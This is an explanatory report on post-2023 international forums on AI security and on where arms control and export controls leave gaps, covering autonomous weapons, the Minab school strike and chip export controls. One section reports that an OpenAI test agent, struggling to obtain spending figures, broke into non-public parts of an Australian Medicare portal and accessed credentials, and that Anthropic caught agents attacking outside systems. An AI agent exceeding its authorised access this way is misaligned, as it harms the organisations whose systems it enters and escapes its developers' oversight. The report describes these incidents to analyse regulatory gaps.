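# New international forums on the security risks of AI, and whether they fill gaps in arms control

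## Arms control, export controls and diplomatic forums before 2023

Since 2023, governments have created international forums to deal with the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A forum is a recurring meeting or body, with its own members and decision rule, in which states discuss or negotiate on a subject. The new forums include summits on the military use of AI, summits on the most advanced civilian models, new discussions and a scientific panel at the United Nations, and direct talks between the United States and China. They add to existing arms control, meaning agreed limits on the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons, and to a parallel system of export controls. States drew up most of these older instruments decades ago, for particular weapons and goods. Governments and analysts disagree about how far the new forums fill gaps in them.

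AI can endanger peace in two main ways, according to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a section of the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Armed forces may adopt the technology irresponsibly, and people may misuse civilian AI for political manipulation, cyberattacks or violence. The instruments that existed before 2023 address these risks very unevenly, partly because they are different kinds of institution.

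### Treaties, regimes and declarations

An arms control treaty is binding under international law, but only on the states that consent to it. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that implements it, has 193 member states and oversees the permanent and verifiable elimination of chemical weapons. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The members meet every year and can settle disputes by voting, so a single government that objects cannot always stop the rest. Quinn reports the results of several roll-call votes in *OPCW*, a summary of the 2021 session. Other treaties work by consensus, which means that a proposal fails if any participating state formally objects.

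An export control regime is a group of supplier states that use shared lists to coordinate their national licensing of sensitive goods and technology. Brockmann and Héau name four main regimes in *The multilateral export control regimes*. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and other delivery systems, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its dual-use list includes lasers, sensors and computers.

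The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War export control system in 1996 and now has 42 participating states. Its members include Russia, India and the United States, but not China. Experts from the member governments review its control lists, and a yearly plenary adopts changes by consensus. Each government applies the lists through its own law and decides alone whether to allow a sale. Every six months, members report their arms transfers to non-members, along with their transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items. The lists change in small technical steps. At the December 2025 plenary, members updated the entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped some temperature sensors they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

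None of this rests on a treaty. The regimes' guidelines and control lists are politically rather than legally binding, as SIPRI explains, and gain legal force only when a government writes them into national law. A growing number of countries outside the regimes also do this. The regimes decide by consensus. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls* notes that this makes decisions harder to reach but makes it more likely that every member will carry them out.

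A summit declaration is looser still, because the host government chooses whom to invite and each guest decides whether to sign. The best-known example on AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 states, including the United States and China, signed at a British summit in November 2023. A government that dislikes a declaration can refuse to sign it but cannot stop others from signing. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of a later summit, in Paris in 2025, but 62 other states signed it.

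The signatories make a political commitment, which is public but not legally binding. A government that breaks it may lose trust and reputation but does not violate international law. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, describes the voluntary nature of such norms as both a strength and a weakness. States can adopt them quickly and revise them as technology changes, and the norms may later become law. But states can also endorse them for appearances without changing their conduct.

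### Weapons, software and the law of war

Most diplomacy on AI and security has concerned autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention. They attack when their sensor readings match a target profile that people have programmed in advance. The person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Many military drones fall outside the definition because a remote operator chooses the target and fires. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and landmines sometimes count as an example. States have still not agreed on a formal definition, and their dispute over the wording is partly about which existing weapons a future agreement would affect.

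A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by the stages of targeting in which each is used. A military staff sets objectives, identifies targets, draws up target lists and chooses the means of attack. Forces then carry out the strike and assess its effect. Autonomous weapons operate only during the strike, while decision-support systems can shape several of the steps, including drawing up the target lists.

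Errors therefore lead to harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may fire at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody dies unless a person acts on it. That safeguard depends on the person's judgment, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. When an officer does little more than approve recommendations, there is less practical difference between the two kinds of system.

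Both fall under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, which require attackers to tell combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible steps to spare civilians. These duties apply to all weapons, including autonomous ones. States dispute how much a commander may leave to a machine while still meeting these duties, and whether new rules should define that limit.

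Frontier AI belongs to a different debate. The British government introduced the term to diplomacy in 2023 for general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. A frontier model of 2023 would therefore not qualify today. These models are civilian products, built mostly by private companies, but they are dual-use, since the same model may help a student, a hacker or an army staff. CIGI considers it nearly impossible to draw a clear line between civilian and military AI in governance. Diplomats have nonetheless treated the two separately, and most of the new forums cover only one of them.

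### A decade of talks on autonomous weapons

Human rights experts were the first to warn publicly about autonomous weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the debate to a 2010 report by Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who asked for safety standards and testing for lethal robotic technology. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged governments in 2013 to declare national moratoriums and proposed a high-level panel to work out a legal framework within a year.

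At the suggestion of Brazil and France, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to convene a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Experts met from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the work since 2017. According to Blanchard and Goussac, one reason for the slow pace was that the autonomous weapons that existed at the time had caused little public outrage, and diplomats thought of fully autonomous ones as weapons of the future.

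The CCW was a suitable forum for the subject. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework treaty of general provisions, to which the parties can add protocols on particular weapons. It rests on two general rules of international humanitarian law, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Its five protocols apply these rules to fragments that x-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties meet every year and may take up new weapons, so supporters of regulation could seek a sixth protocol. The 128 parties include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as the president of the latest review conference stressed in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. An agreement reached there would therefore have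 the support of the major military powers.

The CCW decides by consensus, so each of those powers also has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeats campaigners' charge that some states' use of this rule is largely responsible for years of stalemate. In November 2026 the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

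For about ten years, diplomacy on AI and international security dealt almost only with autonomous weapons, and states discussed those weapons in the CCW. Boulanin calls this a monopoly and says it lasted because autonomous weapons remained the application that worried governments most. Institutional loyalty also helped to keep it in place. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees described a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum for the subject. Russia took a similar position on military AI in general when the Security Council debated it in 2023.

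The CCW was not quite the only body to address AI and security. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Council commissioned a report on new digital technologies, which briefly noted the problem of autonomous weapons, and NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021. But no other worldwide body had a sustained intergovernmental process on the subject. Using the CCW narrowed what diplomats could discuss, because its experts' mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons and focuses largely on humanitarian law. Most states consider wider security questions, such as accidental escalation or the spread of these weapons to armed groups, to be outside that mandate. Neither decision-support systems nor the security risks of civilian AI had a forum of their own.

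### What changed in 2023

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that soon had millions of users and made policymakers and the public far more aware of what AI could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The institute also warned that people could misuse AI tools to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. The letter put AI risk on front pages, but many specialists disagreed with it. Some thought the emphasis on threats to human existence was misplaced, and others doubted that a pause was feasible or would work.

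Boulanin partly attributes the Security Council's first formal session on AI, on 18 July 2023, to the chatbot and the letter. The discussion went well beyond weapons that choose their own targets. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of disinformation and hate speech. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that people could misuse generative AI to develop biological weapons, and that governments should not leave its development solely to private firms. Members also raised the danger of AI in nuclear command and control. In November the British government held its AI Safety Summit on frontier models, and kept military uses off the agenda.

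Interest in military AI beyond autonomous weapons began to grow before the public excitement over chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mainly accounts for the new attention to civilian AI. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) opened in The Hague in February 2023, before the open letter appeared, and originated in a 2021 decision of the Dutch parliament. Its organisers wanted to discuss the whole range of military uses, from logistics to command and control. The United States presented its own political declaration on military AI there. Reports from the battlefield later reinforced interest in military AI. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* links policymakers' attention to decision-support systems in 2025 to reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine.

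The autonomous weapons debate also spread in the autumn of 2023, when a group of states led by Austria took it to the UN General Assembly. All UN members sit in the Assembly and can pass resolutions by vote, so no single state has a veto.

CIGI compared 13 international initiatives on AI and dated seven of them to 2023, which shows how sudden the growth was. Only one, the European Union's AI Act, is a law. The rest are declarations, strategies, recommendations and the like. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them.

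More forums have followed. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) survey them up to the start of 2026. They find a clear separation between civilian and military subjects within the UN. They also record a 2025 Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The table compares the main new forums with the older group of experts under the CCW.

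| Forum | First meeting | Who takes part | Subject | Decision rule | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW experts on autonomous weapons (older, for comparison) | 2014 as a meeting of experts; GGE since 2017 | CCW parties; other states and organisations may attend | Military | Consensus | Reports and draft elements of an instrument |
| REAIM summits | February 2023, The Hague | Governments that the hosts invite, with companies, academics and civil society | Military | Each state decides whether to endorse | Political commitments |
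| US Political Declaration group | Declaration presented in February 2023 | Endorsing states only | Military | Each state decides whether to endorse | Political commitments and help with capacity-building |
| AI Safety Summit and its successors | November 2023, Bletchley Park | Governments that the hosts invite, with companies, researchers and civil society | Civilian | Each state decides whether to sign | Declarations and voluntary company commitments |
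| General Assembly talks on autonomous weapons | First resolution in 2023; consultations in May 2025, New York | All UN members, with outside organisations | Military | Vote on resolutions | Non-binding resolutions and exchanges of views |
| General Assembly exchanges on military AI | Planned for June 2026, Geneva | All UN members and observers, with companies, academics and civil society | Military | Vote on resolutions | Non-binding resolutions and exchanges of views |
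| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Launch in September 2025, New York | Governments and other interested parties | Civilian | Discussion, not negotiation | Exchange of good practice |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Members appointed in early 2026 | 40 experts | Civilian | Experts write the reports | Scientific reports without policy prescriptions |

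## What existing arms control leaves uncovered

Governments that want new rules on AI often say that existing law has gaps, but they use the word for several different problems. A missing treaty calls for negotiation, whereas a treaty that nobody can monitor calls for inspectors or some substitute for them. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, complain that efforts to govern military AI consistently leave out the specifics of why states should regulate it and how they would do so. It helps to separate four kinds of gap:

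- Missing rule: no rule of international law applies to the conduct.
- Disputed meaning: a rule applies, but states disagree about what it requires when AI plays a part.
- Absent states: a rule exists, but some of the states that matter most have not accepted it.
- No means of checking: a rule exists and binds the right states, but outsiders cannot find out whether they comply.

A single case can involve more than one of these gaps. If a government openly breaks a clear rule and suffers no penalty, the law has failed because enforcement is weak, but it has no gap in this sense. CIGI says an international norm is helped to take hold when key states are willing to adopt it, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce it. Adoption fails when states stay out, and verification fails when nobody can check whether a rule is being followed.

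### The law of war and the review of new weapons

International humanitarian law has the widest reach of the older instruments. Its core rules on attacks bind all states as customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules in detail. Article 57, for example, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.

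These rules apply only once an armed conflict exists, so they do not cover an AI error that pushes two countries towards war. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes such a near miss in September 2026. American forces were preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because an intelligence assessment indicated that China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials then discovered that a chatbot had invented the claim. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and the law of the sea restricts boarding ships, but neither sets a standard for testing an AI-generated assessment before acting on it.

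Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers could use it lawfully in the conditions they are likely to meet. Such a review could stop an autonomous weapon whose users cannot limit its effects.

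The Article 36 duty to review new weapons has three weaknesses when applied to AI. First, its meaning is open to dispute. Software that recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. A system that learns, or that its maker updates every few weeks, may also differ from the version that the lawyers approved, and Article 36 does not specify when a change requires a fresh review. Second, several military powers are not parties to the treaty, including the United States, India, Israel and Pakistan, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. Third, outsiders cannot check the reviews, because a government need not publish them or show them to anyone. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, records that states at regional consultations in 2025 offered legal review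 as one of their national good practices. This is encouraging, but other governments must rely on each state's own account of how strict its reviews are.

The bans and limits in the CCW's protocols still hold when software controls the weapon. A laser designed to blind people is illegal whether a soldier or a computer aims it. Autonomous weapons have no protocol of their own, but the parties adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles on them in 2019. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

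### Treaties on particular weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 define what they ban largely by its purpose. A party to the biological treaty may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The chemical treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. Because neither ban depends on a list, making a new poison as a weapon is already illegal, even if an AI model proposed it. Both treaties also require governments to stop people on their territory from doing what the state may not do.

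A breach is much more likely to be detected under the chemical treaty than under the biological one. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, but their routine work relies heavily on lists of known chemicals, so they could miss a newly designed one. The biological treaty has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

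The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its parties to have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that the others do not divert nuclear material to make them. An AI model that helped an engineer design a warhead would not change these obligations, and the engineer would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But the treaty does not bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined, and it does not regulate how nuclear powers command the weapons they already have, including their use of AI to do so.

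Some of these absences matter less because of Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, which binds every UN member. Governments must not help non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts by those actors to obtain them, and control related materials, including technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons. But the definition of related materials includes only technology that already falls under treaties and other multilateral arrangements or appears on national control lists, so whether it covers an AI model depends on those treaties, arrangements and lists. A committee of the Council reviews governments' reports on their own laws but has no inspectors.

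The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates transfers of conventional arms. A party must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and it must assess other risks before approving an export. The treaty covers eight categories of equipment, from battle tanks to small arms, together with their ammunition and parts. An armed drone can fall into one of these categories, with or without AI, but targeting software sold separately does not fit easily into any of them. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign.

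Nearly all these treaties regulate objects, mainly by imposing duties on states. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that this leaves arms control unprepared for frontier models. They cite an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, which says that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. The article also contrasts the large physical plants a nuclear arsenal needs with AI, which is digital and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz add that inspectors could verify nuclear treaties with physical measurements, but that AI has no accepted equivalent.

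Nuclear weapons serve as the main comparison partly because hostile powers have a long record of agreements on them. Biology may be a closer match for civilian AI. Work on a dangerous pathogen needs little space, most of the relevant research is peaceful, and much of it takes place outside government. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspections, so states can widely accept a ban long before they agree on how to verify it.

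### A targeting system and the school in Minab

The American attack on Iran in 2026 tested how humanitarian law applies to a decision-support system. On 28 February, the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies on officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders select targets and coordinate operations.

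The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and play markings. At least one intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

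The White House wanted an overwhelming assault, which left little time, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some officers expected the software to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm mitigation staff by roughly 90 per cent, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.

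The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The officials blamed overreliance on AI, along with old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The head of US Central Command has said that people kept final authority over targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision. These statements are compatible with the officials' account, because automation bias can affect the person who makes the final decision.

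In September 2026, UN investigators assessing the strike under existing law found reasonable grounds to believe that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. They concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, because it knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and did not adequately verify its intelligence. The investigators wrote that this intelligence placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, which differs somewhat from the account of the Pentagon officials, who emphasised the building's outdated classification.

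The investigators reached this finding without a special rule on AI, so the strike does not reveal a missing rule. But states have not agreed on what the existing rule's phrase "everything feasible" requires when software produces targets faster than a staff can examine them. An officer might have to look at recent images behind each recommendation, or it might be enough to know that the system had performed well in tests. Within months of the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but no treaty had required the Pentagon to have one.

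The other two kinds of gap are also present. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, so its absence matters more for Article 36 than for the strike. Checking compliance is a bigger problem. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and UN investigators cannot compel it to hand over Maven's records. Outsiders can establish what the missiles hit, but not how much the software's recommendation influenced the people who approved the target.

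### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose a person with some laboratory training asks a general-purpose model for help making a dangerous virus, and the model gives instructions that work. The law clearly covers the person's actions, whether the instructions came from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges governments to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to outlaw the attempt.

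The developer's position is much less clear. The biological treaty forbids states to help other states make biological weapons and requires national measures against their development. But it contains no specific duty to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, to refuse certain questions or to report misuse. One government could argue that the treaty's general duty of prevention already covers these steps, and another that the duty covers only pathogens, equipment and people who intend harm. The treaty's wording does not settle the matter, so this is a case of disputed meaning. It is similarly unclear whether a model, or the advice it gives, is "technology" that a state must control under Resolution 1540.

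Nearly every country has joined the biological treaty, and the resolution also binds the few that have not, such as Israel, so absent states are a minor problem here. The lack of any means of checking compliance is a bigger problem than in ordinary biology, because even an inspector with access to every laboratory would not learn what a user at home had obtained from a model. The company may have a record of the conversation if the model runs on its servers, but if the user has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, there may be no record outside the user's computer.

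### An agent that breaks into another state's systems

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, for instance by browsing the web and running programs. OpenAI had asked the agent, an experimental model, to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble obtaining the figures, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It then entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The company's models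 had also accessed systems of three other Australian agencies without permission.

Australia did not notice the intrusion. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, writes that the agent gained high-level access to write files to the server, and that OpenAI discovered the breach only on 11 August, after 54 days. The company took another 30 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it did so through a public mailbox for security disclosures. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised. Its *How we will do better for Australia*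 (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such events.

None of the arms control treaties applies, because the agent was not a weapon in any of their categories and there was no armed conflict. The law of state responsibility and the law on computer crime are more relevant, but both usually depend on a human decision. A state is normally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. The Lowy Institute article notes that nobody has suggested the US government ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. If a person at a foreign intelligence service had done the same thing, Australia could have treated it as a deliberate act by that state.

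States also have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of another state. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. Even if it applies broadly, it would be hard to show that Washington knew about an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet discovered. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that includes both countries, requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access to computers when it is intentional. Australian law also prohibits computer intrusion, and a government task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law suits AI that can act in this way.

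The Medicare breach is therefore the clearest of the three cases of a missing rule. No treaty sets a standard of care for companies that test agents on the open internet, or requires a company or its home government to warn a foreign state about an unintended intrusion. The breach did little practical harm, and one incident is weak evidence for a new treaty, but the Lowy Institute article mentions that Anthropic also caught its own agents attacking outside systems in August. A future agent could reach a hospital network or a military system, and the government that found it would have to decide whether it was under attack.

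The table sets the three cases against the four kinds of gap.

| Case | Missing rule | Disputed meaning | Absent states | No means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven and the Minab school | No for the strike, which humanitarian law covers | Yes: how much checking a software recommendation needs, and whether Article 36 covers such software | Partly: the United States is outside Additional Protocol I, but customary law binds it | Yes: the Pentagon controls the evidence on the role of AI |
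| A model that helps someone make a pathogen | No for the person; no specific duty for the developer | Yes: whether the duty to prevent biological weapons extends to AI models | Hardly: Resolution 1540 binds all UN members | Yes: the biological treaty has no inspectors, and downloaded models may leave no record |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | Yes: no treaty duty to prevent or report unintended intrusions by private agents | Yes: how much care a state owes when companies on its territory cause harm through networks | Not the main problem, since no treaty on the subject exists to join | Yes: Australia learned of the breach from the company |

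### Whether existing law is enough

Some governments deny that AI creates any legal gap in war. The United States has made this case most fully in the debate on autonomous weapons. It points out that humanitarian law regulates what people do with weapons, whatever the technology. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war treats distinction and proportionality as duties of persons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgments. A commander who cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians when using a system may not use it at all. On this view, the law already prohibits the uses that worry campaigners, and a new ban would further prohibit only uses that are now lawful.

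The argument is also practical, since a treaty must define the technology it restricts and that definition may soon be out of date. A general duty to spare civilians does not depend on such a definition. American diplomats have told the CCW that more precise and better-informed weapons could reduce civilian casualties, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. CIGI reports another objection, that work on new norms would draw attention and resources away from applying existing law. The UN finding on Minab supports the American view, as do the purpose-based bans on chemical and biological weapons, which cover inventions their drafters could not foresee.

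The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, agrees that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. But it has warned, A News reports, that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules protecting civilians harder to follow. A commander may honestly believe that a weapon will strike only military vehicles, yet have no good way of knowing how it will behave in a crowded street. Existing law does not specify how predictable a weapon must be, how large an area it may search or how long it may operate before someone checks on it, so each government can decide for itself. The ICRC and many states therefore want a treaty that bans the least predictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that limits the rest.

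They can also cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States adopted it even though a general prohibition of unnecessary suffering already existed, because they did not want to leave each army to decide whether its own lasers broke that rule. Other supporters of new norms, according to CIGI, want regulation to cover military AI from production and sale to deployment and use. The rules on attacks apply only at the end of that process.

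The United States argues persuasively that the law still applies to attacks that use AI, but its argument is weaker where the law's meaning is disputed. Investigators could condemn the Minab strike afterwards, but the officers who used Maven had no agreed standard for how closely to check its recommendations. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have set one, because people approved the targets that Maven recommended. More detailed rules alone would not have given outsiders access to the Pentagon's records.

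The argument is much weaker outside armed conflict, because it assumes that the relevant decision is made by a user whom the law already binds. A person who makes a pathogen is such a user, but the company that trained the model may be better able to prevent the harm. In the Medicare breach, the user was a developer running a test that required only a figure for spending on skin medicines.

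## What export controls can and cannot do about AI

Arms control treaties mostly bind states, whereas export controls apply directly to the companies that supply a technology. A government can impose export controls without the consent of the buyer's government, and it can fine exporters that violate them. This makes them attractive for AI, which depends on chips and machines that few companies can make. But AI also depends on software, which is far easier to copy and send abroad.

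### How a shared control works

A shared control begins when a member of one of the four regimes proposes a new entry for that regime's list. The entry usually sets a technical threshold, such as a power level for lasers. Once the members agree by consensus, each government writes the entry into its own law. The European Union does this for all its member states by amending an annex to its dual-use regulation. An exporter whose product matches the entry must then apply for a licence, stating who will receive the product and for what purpose. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

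Controls can cover knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", as the chip industry association SEMI (2026) explains. An engineer could do this in a phone call or on a factory tour.

Of the four regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement comes closest to AI itself, because its dual-use list covers electronics, computers and some of the equipment for making chips. The other three touch AI only where it meets a particular weapon:

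- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers drones as well as missiles, along with guidance equipment and software. It is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, whether a person or a program steers them.
- The Australia Group covers dangerous pathogens, chemical ingredients and laboratory equipment. Its lists include machines that assemble DNA and some of the software that runs them.
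- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and reactors, and dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. It took over the atomic energy list of CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

None of these lists includes general-purpose AI models. If a chatbot explained how to grow a virus, the Australia Group's controls might still stop the user from importing the virus or a fermenter, but they would not affect the explanation. The regimes also control technical information about listed goods, but they exempt information in the public domain.

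### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia by design. According to NTI, the negotiations that created it followed a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many other members have used export controls to keep technology from Russia, but Russia can still veto what goes on the shared list.

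SIPRI reports that Russia has used that veto to block several additions. The other members cannot easily remove Russia. It would neither vote for its own removal nor leave, according to a report summarised in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls. Membership gives it international status and a way to stop proposals that could harm its interests. The deadlock has mainly affected newer technologies, including quantum computers and semiconductors. The 2025 plenary still agreed on small technical updates.

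Like-minded states have responded by writing the blocked entries into their own laws. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits to the EU list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). This was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to the Financial Times, cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025).

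These parallel lists get around the veto but partly defeat the purpose of a regime, which is to stop a buyer from turning to another supplier. A Wassenaar member that has not adopted the blocked entries can still sell the goods without breaking any commitment, and so can China, which is still not a member. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) quotes a diplomatic source who said that China would go through the same admission process as any other country. All 42 members would have to agree, and the source expected different views among them. If China joined, it would also gain a veto.

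### Chip-making machines

The earliest point at which governments can control AI is the factory equipment that makes advanced chips. The leading makers of this equipment are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all restrict its sale through national rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the United States extended its rules in October 2023 to more equipment for making chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions. American law also covers some equipment made abroad with American technology or software. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, widened that provision in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

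From 2023, a few foreign chipmakers with factories in China were an exception and could bring in most American equipment without a licence. BIS ended this exception in August 2025, according to its page of official notices, *News and Updates* (2026). BIS said it would license these companies to keep their existing Chinese factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

Companies can get around export controls by shipping machines indirectly, even when the machines are the size of a room and hard to smuggle. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, sent equipment worth about $126 million without a licence to South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum. The case shows that the US can penalise exporters heavily, but the penalty came more than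 three years after the machines had left.

### Advanced chips

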